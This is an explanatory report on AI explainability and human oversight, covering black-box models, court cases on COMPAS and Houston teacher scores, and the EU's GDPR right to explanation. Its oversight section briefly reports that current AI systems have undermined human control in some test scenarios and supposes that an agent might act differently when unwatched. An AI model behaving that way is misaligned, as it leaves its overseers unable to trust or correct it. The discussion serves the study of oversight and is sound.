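# Explaining AI Decisions and Keeping Machines under Human Control

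## What it means for an AI system to be unexplained or out of control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work people associate with thinking, such as reading, judging, predicting and planning. Two complaints about it recur in parliaments, courts and newspapers. The first is that AI systems make or shape decisions about people, and nobody can explain a given decision. People who make this complaint usually have a bank, an employer or a public authority in mind. The second is that AI systems may come to act in ways that people do not want and cannot stop. This worry tends to be about the most capable systems and their successors. The two complaints often run together because both seem to start from the fact that the people who build modern AI do not write down how it is to behave.

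AI systems differ widely in what they do. Lenders use them to score applicants, and hospitals use them to screen scans. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), heard about systems that profile prisoners, flag workers for disciplinary action and recognise faces in public places. Other systems, such as chatbots, write text, images or computer code on request. Some are agents, which pursue an objective by taking their own steps, such as running programs or searching the web. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over a hundred experts, reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they may work for hours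 with nobody approving each step.

### Written rules and trained numbers

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a programmer wrote. If a bank's program refuses every applicant with more than three late payments in a year, that rule is in the code. Somebody chose the number three, and a rejected applicant can, in principle, ask that person to defend it.

A trained model comes about differently. Its developers choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, the weights, and collect a large set of examples, say past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Training software runs the examples through the model, measures the error E between the model's outputs and the known answers, and shifts every weight w a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

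new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. The software repeats this many times. Nobody picks the final values of the weights. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman, a researcher at Berkeley, explains that developers choose the design of the model and the setting in which it learns, but typically do not determine the specific parameters or how the model reaches an answer.

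Training alone does not make a model hard to follow. Suppose the whole model is one weighted sum:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × late payments + b

Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b, but a clerk can still see from them that each late payment lowers the score by, for example, twelve points. The model is interpretable, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow its working directly, even though no one wrote its rule.

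Models become harder to explain as they grow larger and deeper. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most of today's prominent AI, thousands of such sums pass through a simple nonlinear function and become the inputs to another layer of sums, and this repeats through many layers. Bengio and colleagues explain that in a network for images, the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. Developers do not specify any of these features. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can have hundreds of billions of weights. A late payment has no weight of its own in such a model, and its effect on the output depends on everything else in the input. The model is therefore a black box, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how one leads to the other.

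### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and scale

People call a system a black box for different reasons. In her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell sorted the sources of opacity into secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale of the model.

A company or state agency chooses secrecy to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. Lack of expertise is a barrier because reading code is a specialist skill, and most people could do nothing with the code if they had it. Scale is a barrier even for experts, because the system relies on mathematics in very many dimensions, which does not match the way human beings reason. One of Burrell's examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person describing how to tell a 7 from an 8 would mention a horizontal bar or a closed loop. The network does not divide the task into parts of that kind,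 so even an expert who examines its workings cannot find a reason of the sort a person would give.

Disclosure can solve the problem of secrecy. If a court orders a lender to hand over its scoring formula and the formula is short, people can see how it works. When the obstacle is lack of expertise, disclosure helps only if someone qualified, such as an auditor or an expert witness, reads the material for the public. Disclosure does little when the obstacle is scale. Several companies publish the complete weights of their large language models, and the people who download them still cannot fully trace how a particular answer arises, though they can run their own tests on the model. A law that requires openness can therefore achieve it and still leave an applicant as puzzled as before. The causes also overlap in practice. A vendor whose product is a simple table of points may be happy to let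 customers assume that they couldn't understand the mathematics.

### What counts as an explanation

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes the definitions of explainable AI as "in a bit of flux" and adopts a pragmatic one, under which explainable AI is whatever makes AI understandable to people. The US standards agency NIST (2023), in its AI Risk Management Framework, distinguishes three common terms by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user.

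Computer scientists more often define these terms differently, and their usage is easier to apply. Transparency concerns the information available about a system, including whether an organisation uses it, who built it, on what data, and how often it errs. Transparency comes first because people who do not know that software played a part in a decision have no reason to ask about it, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often in that position. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. Interpretability is a property of the model, and means that a person can follow how it works without help. A system can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a language model with published weights is in one respect very transparent but still hard to explain, while a bank might give every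 applicant accurate reasons and keep its model secret.

When nobody can follow a model directly, developers can use a second method to explain its output afterward, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Such an explanation can sound plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. The same concern applies to the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before an answer.

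It also matters whether an explanation covers one decision or the whole system. In 2020 students in England learned that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly from their schools' past results. The algorithm was simple, as Brookings notes. An explanation of one student's grade would have shown that the school's record pulled it down. Only an account of the whole system could reveal that the method favoured rich schools, which is why students protested in cities around the country. Conversely, a person may understand in general how a credit model works but have no idea why her own application failed. She may most want a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change, such as two fewer late payments.

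### Who asks, and what each of them needs

An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a loan applicant. Liao and Varshney's central argument is that how well an explanation works depends on what its recipient already knows and wants to do with it. Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers about 16 AI applications and collected more than 50 questions that users ask. Many were about the training data, how well the system performed, or what users could do with its output, rather than how the model worked internally.

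Researchers divide the audiences for explanations in several ways. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), for example, lists users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. When a decision is about a person, most requests for an explanation come from four parties.

A person affected by an automated decision wants to know whether it rests on a mistake, whether it is worth contesting, and what to change before trying again. For a credit score, naming the late payment that lowered it may be enough. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI training would need to know about such decisions, concluded that current explanations rarely meet the needs of those affected. It also noted that technical methods leave out what the organisation intends by using the system.

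The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or inform decisions. Its reviewer is the employee, such as a loan officer, caseworker or doctor, who sees the system's output and must decide whether to act on it. The reviewer needs to be able to tell when a particular output might be wrong. Reviewers' needs also change over time. A doctor who is new to a risk-scoring tool wants an overview of it, and later, when seeing a patient, wants to know what produced that patient's score.

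Regulators look for patterns across thousands of decisions, so a single case is useful to them mainly as a sample. They also want documents that will withstand an audit. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that such rigour and formality may conflict with the simplicity that end users want, so one document will seldom suit both groups.

Developers want to find faults, and can use detail that would overwhelm anyone else. In practice, they have also benefited most from explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews inside organisations that used these techniques, found that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single outputs, mostly to audit models before release. People affected by the decisions seldom saw them. The evidence is some years old and comes from interviews, but it is a reason to ask what vendors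 mean when they call a system explainable, since they may mean only that their own engineers have good debugging tools.

### Oversight and its loss

Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, check, correct and stop an AI system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide it into monitoring and intervening. Their example is a hospital tool that analyses CT scans of the head, marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist corrects an error in the report on one patient. A system designer watches the tool's performance over many patients and retrains it if its accuracy drifts. A compliance officer can use patient reports to require that retraining. Each of them needs to understand enough to notice a problem and have enough power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that without that power, oversight becomes an illusion in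 which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues use a demanding definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to "no clear path to regaining control" and includes both cases in which people passively hand control over and cases in which an AI system actively undermines it. According to the same document, today's systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about components of loss of control, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

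Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writing on the subject never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, through a continual loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. An office manager who wants the building at 20°C, give or take two degrees, has control if the thermostat reads the temperature correctly and the heating is strong enough for the weather. By this definition, people could lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, because AI disrupted it, even if no AI system gained control of anything. The definition is clear and useful, but it makes the term less focused. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long been possible, whereas most people who use the phrase mean something new and much worse.

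### Unexplained is not the same as uncontrolled

The tool for head scans is under human control even if it is a complete black box. If it is a large neural network, no one in the hospital can trace how it gets from the pixels to the probability, and its developers may not be able to either. But the tool does not treat patients itself. The radiologist sees the same scan and can overrule the software, and the hospital can switch it off and go back to reading scans unaided.

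Conversely, people may understand a machine but be unable to stop it, as happened with the Morris worm. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the early internet from a computer at MIT. The program checked whether each computer it reached was already running a copy. Because an administrator could protect a machine by faking a positive result, Morris had the program copy itself anyway on every seventh positive result. This was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until many of them crashed or froze. When Morris saw this, he asked a friend to send an anonymous message explaining how to remove the program, but the worm had damaged the network so badly that few people received the message in time, according to the FBI's account, *The Morris Worm*. A better explanation of the program would not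 have helped Morris, who had written it by hand and already understood it completely. However, the worm was not AI, and administrators cleared it within days, so it falls well short of what most researchers mean by loss of control.

### What a person must know to correct a machine

Morris lacked causal power, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists first among the conditions for effective oversight. A person with a broken stop button lacks it too. The overseer also needs self-control, which can fail through simple boredom when someone watches a fleet of driverless vehicles for hours and nothing happens. Another condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk. The overseer also needs what the paper calls epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what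 could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would bring about.

Explanations bear on this last condition, which requires only that the overseer know enough. Sterz and colleagues say outright that the overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation. A radiologist gets most of the necessary knowledge from the scan and needs little from inside the network. A loan officer has less to go on, because nobody will know for years, if ever, whether the applicant would have repaid, so the officer needs other grounds for overruling a score. Someone supervising an agent three hours into a task would have to know what it has done, what it is about to do, and whether stopping it halfway would leave things worse than letting it finish. If the agent might behave differently when nobody is watching, a record of its past actions may not be enough. What must people know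 about a machine to correct it, and how much of that knowledge has to come from inside the machine?

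## The case for demanding explanations before relying on AI

Many people think that software should help decide whether a man goes to prison or a teacher keeps her job only if somebody can explain the decision. Some want to be able to challenge a decision or hold someone accountable for it. Others want to find out whether the software is faulty, or to know its rules so that they can plan around them.

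### Contesting a decision

Before the state takes away someone's job or liberty, that person should have a chance to answer the case against them, which they cannot do without knowing its grounds. If software supplies those grounds, the authority must either reveal them or not use the software.

Teachers in Houston, Texas, put this argument to a federal court in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated them partly with a program from the software company SAS. The program compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. It then divided the resulting "value-added" score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

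teacher gain index = value-added score ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low value-added scores an official reason not to renew a contract.

SAS treated its code as a trade secret and showed it to neither the teachers nor the district. The district did not check the scores, and conceded that any teacher who tried to reproduce one would fail. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than a teacher would get, could not reproduce one either. The district would not promptly correct even a proven mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everyone else's score.

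The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough and that the controllers should have been able to test the samples themselves. Smith decided that teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores, but he did not order SAS to open its code. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the algorithm secret.

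He allowed this claim to go forward without finally deciding it, but dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching. The district settled that October. Ravitch (2017) reported in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* that the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge the scores. It also paid $237,000 towards the legal costs, according to the AFT, the national teachers' union.

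Eric Loomis had less success. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that compares an offender with a group of similar people and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation, and imposed sentences that included a total of six years of confinement.

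Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed its inputs, and Loomis argued that this kept him from checking its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). His COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and the court reasoned that he could have corrected any wrong answer and disputed the scores. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required every report with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including one about Northpointe's secrecy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

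The courts differed over how much a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court thought it enough to see the program's inputs and output, whereas Smith wanted teachers to be able to verify the calculation itself. Smith mentioned Loomis's case only in a footnote, as one where the score was not the determinative factor. He thought a hearing officer in Houston could not freely ignore the number that the district used to identify bad teachers. This difference between the cases is real, but it depends on trusting a judge's account of his own reasoning. At sentencing, Loomis's trial judge gave the scores as a reason, and he said only later that the sentence would have been the same without them. Smith's approach protects people better, because a program given a correct list of arrests can still weigh them wrongly.

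To contest a decision, the person affected and any lawyer or expert acting for them need a faithful account of that particular decision, with the data and enough of the method to check the result. The Houston teachers needed to redo the calculation, so a plain-language summary would not have been enough. Both programs were black boxes only because companies kept them secret, so disclosure could have solved much of the problem. An expert given a large neural network could rerun it and catch a clerical error, but might still be unable to tell whether the score was justified.

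### Having someone who can answer for it

Even if a computer-generated score is correct, a teacher who loses her job because of it may still ask who decided this and why. "The computer" is a poor answer, because software cannot owe anybody a justification or be penalized. People who have power over others owe them reasons. They cannot honestly give reasons for a result they do not understand, so they should not act on it.

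The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues called this requirement "explicability" in *AI4People* (2018). They compared six sets of ethical principles for AI with the traditional principles of medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just, and concluded that AI needed one more. Explicability combines intelligibility, which means understanding how a system works, with accountability, which means knowing who is responsible for how it works. They thought the other principles depended on it. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does, and they cannot correct an injustice without knowing whom to hold responsible.

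Houston's school district pushed teachers out based on scores that it could not check and that SAS would not let anyone else check. In Wisconsin, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the state Supreme Court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how the program worked, and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about it, but the court refused over Abrahamson's dissent. She would have required any judge who considers a score from such a tool to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record.

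Answerability matters to the public and regulators as well as to the person affected by a decision. All three need an account of the whole system, covering who chose it, what it is for, how well it works and who can overrule it. The person affected also needs a reason for the decision that a named official is willing to defend.

The weakest premise is that people must understand a result to be responsible for it. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving without knowing what the driver was thinking, and a legislature could similarly make deployers liable for their software. Defenders of explicability can reply that having to pay compensation might make organisations more careful, but a man in prison would still not know why he was there.

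### Finding faults that accuracy figures hide

Explanations can also prevent harm, whether or not anyone has a right to them. A model may have dangerous faults that ordinary tests miss, and people who can read the model may notice some of them. So when mistakes could kill, somebody should be able to read the model before anyone relies on it.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best-known example. A project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly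 chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The project also tried a program that produced readable rules. One was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was lower than average. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent asthmatics home, it would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low.

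Accuracy figures could not reveal this. Researchers measure accuracy on patients whom the model has not seen, but these patients had received the same kind of care as those in the training data. Asthmatics in the test data also tended to survive, so a model that rated them as low risk got credit for it. The data could show only

P(death | asthma, usual care),

the probability that an asthmatic patient dies when hospitals treat asthmatics as they normally do. The decision to send someone home depends on

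P(death | asthma, no hospital care),

which may be much higher. In slides titled *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), Caruana noted that such a model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, and the model predicts that correctly.

Nobody saw the asthma rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers assumed it was there because the networks had trained on the same data. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar faults nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and therefore looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned that asthma lowered the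 risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

Caruana and colleagues then returned to data on 14,199 of these patients, with 46 characteristics for each, and trained a model of this form:

g(expected risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one characteristic, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of characteristics, β₀ is a constant, and g is a fixed function that puts the risk on a scale where the parts add up. A doctor can look at every curve. In this case, making the model readable did not make it less accurate. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. Its curves showed the asthma effect again, and also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues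 suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert could delete or redraw a misleading curve.

On this argument, developers and the doctors who approve a tool need an explanation, but patients do not. The explanation must show how the whole model works, because a list of reasons for one patient's score might not include asthma. Researchers who study the internals of large language models hope to catch dangerous behaviour in a similar way. However, someone must also recognise that a pattern is wrong. Anyone with medical knowledge could easily do that for asthma, but with less familiar patterns, a reviewer might keep a false one or delete a true one.

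Critics who would rather judge a system by its outcomes, such as the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, could ask for a clinical trial instead of an explanation. The pneumonia project's researchers were planning a trial, but they excluded the neural networks because the trial might have exposed patients to the faults it was meant to find.

### Knowing the rules in advance

Even a model that makes no errors can leave people unable to defend their interests. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. They need to know the rules beforehand to plan, and afterwards to object if someone has misapplied them. Most people cannot avoid dealing with employers, lenders and public authorities. If these institutions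 decide by rules that nobody can learn, people lose some control over their lives, so the institutions owe them explanations.

Someone who wants a mortgage in three years has to make decisions now, such as whether to close a credit card or change jobs. A lender's secret model might perfectly predict her chance of repaying and still give her no idea what to do. She needs the lender's general rules in terms she can act on and, if the lender refuses her, a counterfactual explanation.

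The Houston teachers made a related argument that the rating system was unconstitutionally vague because it gave them no notice of how to earn a higher score. Judge Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected this argument. He found it enough that the school district had told teachers they could lose their jobs over a low score and had described in general how the system worked. American constitutional law, as he applied it, protected the teachers' chance to find mistakes in their scores but did not entitle them to know how to improve.

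Self-advocacy also has practical limits. Knowing the rules helps most when people can act on them, but COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, which nobody can change. Some people will use published rules to game the system. If a lender retrains its model every few months, last year's explanation may be useless to someone who planned around it.

### From arguments to policy

Most of these concerns had reached international policy before Vredenburgh's article appeared. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles under which people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Under the 2024 revision, people should get this information only "where feasible and useful". This is a significant qualification because a deployer can say that explaining a large neural network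 is not feasible.

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under it, people should know when AI informs a decision about them and be able to ask for the reasons for decisions that affect their rights. They should also be able to contact a staff member who has the power to correct the decision, so that they can contest it and someone is answerable for it. UNESCO accepts that explainability may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security. Neither document is binding, although the European Union has since turned some of the same demands into law.

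Campaigners often go further. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, says that any system a government uses to support consequential decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) adds that many of the most popular kinds of AI do not meet its standards.

In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights treats opaque AI systems as a threat to the right to an effective remedy. In September 2026 it called for a dedicated AI Bill and a single independent regulator. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee also asks for stronger safeguards on automated decisions and warns that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not make human involvement meaningful. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*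 that organisations whose systems significantly affect people would have to disclose that they use AI and give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use it for. But people could know what a system is for without knowing why it turned them down.

The Committee also wants to move more responsibility onto developers, who can currently pass liability to deployers that know less about the system. As Rijo reports, the same Bill would prohibit very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control.

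BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer organisations, focuses on individual customers. The EU's AI Act already contains a right to an explanation, and BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for guidelines that would make it useful. BEUC wants the guidelines to clarify how this right fits with data protection law. It wants organisations that deploy AI to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one. It also wants customers to learn which data about them the system used and how it reached the result, and to have a clear path from the explanation to a formal complaint.

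BEUC also expects the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the law, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight. That is a lot to expect from a bank's letter to a customer, because a bank that bought its model may not know how well the vendor validated it, and even if it does, it has little reason to volunteer evidence for a complaint against itself.

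## What the law requires when a machine decides about a person

People in the European Union (EU) can demand an explanation when software alone makes an important decision about them. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right. In February 2025, in a case about a phone contract, the EU's highest court ruled that it does.

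### Ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

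D&B had told CK little more than her score and that it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her social and demographic background. The score was puzzling because it indicated very good credit. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B, and the judgment became final, but CK still received nothing more. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city refused, saying that D&B had already done enough. She challenged that refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court.

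This court had to specify what D&B had to tell CK, and appointed an expert to advise it. The expert thought CK should see the personal data used in the calculation (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court thought no one could verify D&B's account with less. But the formula might be a trade secret, and the list would contain other people's data, so the court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to proceed.

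### What the company must tell her

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. The article entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court reasoned that this information is meant to help people contest such decisions, as the GDPR allows, and that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons. D&B therefore had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, in a way that let her see which data it had used.

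The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear and plausible account of some other calculation does not satisfy the GDPR. If D&B calculated one score to show CK and another for the phone operator, it must explain how it arrived at the operator's score and why the two differ.

Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the law. The judges thought that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough for the person who receives it. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, in which D&B would tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result. If D&B told her that she would have passed with a different address, she would know what to object to, even if she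 was unlikely to move house to get a phone contract. If she would have passed as a man, she might have a claim for sex discrimination.

Austrian law ordinarily denied people access to their data where this would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle the question in advance. A company that wants to withhold information from the person concerned must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The company may be allowed to keep its formula secret, but it cannot refuse to give any explanation on the grounds of secrecy.

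Three months later, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling in a separate case, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports. In December 2018, a man had filed a data protection complaint against a credit agency, which responded, in effect, that it had nothing to explain because it made no automated decisions. It came out only during the court case that the agency had sent companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018. The agency claimed trade secrecy, but despite repeated requests it did not identify the secrets or submit them to the judges. About six and a half years after the complaint, the court gave the agency four weeks to explain how it had used the man's data to produce the scores.

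The GDPR's general right to see one's personal data has proved a less successful route to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judges pointed to this right as the way to check that the data are correct. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in June 2026 that the right does not cover the general economic statistics that a credit bureau feeds into its formula. The court rejected a man's argument that the statistics concerned him because the bureau had chosen them based on his age and place of residence. It left open whether the bureau must disclose them as part of the logic of its decision.

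### Whether the right existed before 2025

The CJEU's ruling ended an argument that began before the GDPR took effect. In a 2017 paper, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that a right to explanation of automated decisions "does not exist" in the GDPR. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision. Recitals are the introductory notes to an EU law, and they help judges interpret it but are not binding by themselves. The European Parliament had wanted an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out.

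Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require companies to tell people about the "logic involved" when they collect or obtain data. This usually happens before any decision, so a company can only describe its system in general terms. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her co-authors concluded that it promises the same general description, even to someone who asks after a refusal. They thought "right to be informed" was a better name for this.

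Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, which a general description may not do. Tristan Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, argues from the structure of the GDPR that a request under Article 15 would be pointless if it produced only what the company had to disclose beforehand. An earlier CJEU ruling, on the Austrian postal service, had treated Article 15 as the more specific right. By 2023 Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the CJEU, was reading Article 15 to include "the reasons for a certain result". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, thought his opinion leaned towards a right to explanation.

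The 2017 paper is wrong about the law today, but its reading of the text was reasonable, and the CJEU had to rely on recital 71 and the general purpose of the GDPR to reach a different one. Wachter and Mittelstadt also did much to shape later developments. With the computer scientist Chris Russell, they soon proposed that companies give people counterfactual explanations without revealing the internal workings of their algorithms, which is close to what the judges suggested for CK.

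### A pyrrhic victory?

Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, thinks people like CK won less than it seems. Metikoš's *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the ruling "a pyrrhic victory for contestation" because it excludes in-depth technical information from the explanation and makes people go through a burdensome balancing procedure when a trade secret is involved. People get an account they can understand, but they may be less able to assess the system independently.

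The case for the ruling is that most people could do nothing with a formula, and that before 2025 a company could claim to owe them only a general description of its system. The judges said that a formula alone is not enough, but they did not rule out disclosing one. Radtke also points out that if someone needs the algorithm to check a company's explanation, a national court can still order limited disclosure, for example by examining the algorithm itself without showing it to the other side.

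This answer is good for an applicant who wants to know which fact led to her rejection, but weaker for CK, who had reason to suspect that D&B's account was false. She cannot check that account by reading a short plain-language summary, because D&B would write the summary. She has to rely on an authority or a judge to compare it with the real calculation, perhaps without seeing that calculation herself. The Houston teachers were better protected in one respect, since their district agreed not to dismiss them over scores that they could not independently test. Metikoš is right about verification, and the years that CK spent in court suggest that "burdensome" is a fair description.

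### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

CK could use Article 15(1)(h) only because her case fell under another provision, Article 22. Article 22 bars companies and authorities from making decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

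A great deal therefore depends on the word "solely". A lender might have an employee click "approve" on every result and say that a person decided. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected this. They wanted the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so that the review is more than a gesture. (Whether competent reviewers actually catch a machine's errors is another matter.)

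Credit agencies could also argue that they did not have to explain their scores because they made no decision. In CK's case, D&B calculated the score, but the phone operator refused her the contract. The CJEU addressed this argument in December 2023, after a person who could not get a loan brought a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The judges ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to because it had not calculated it.

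Authorities and courts have since applied the SCHUFA ruling to other scores. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had acted unlawfully when its fully automated scoring led to a consumer being denied an energy contract. A court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain individually which factors lay behind a score of 85.96%. But it is hard to say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". If a loan officer looks at the score, a payslip and the applicant's bank statements, somebody has to establish which of them decided the outcome, and the main evidence is the loan officer's own account. Eric Loomis faced the same problem in Wisconsin, where the judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

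The largest penalty in this area is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities work together, reported it in October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber's software had locked drivers out of their accounts with no human decision. The lockouts were temporary when fraud was suspected or customers' ratings were too low, and permanent when the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while locked out.

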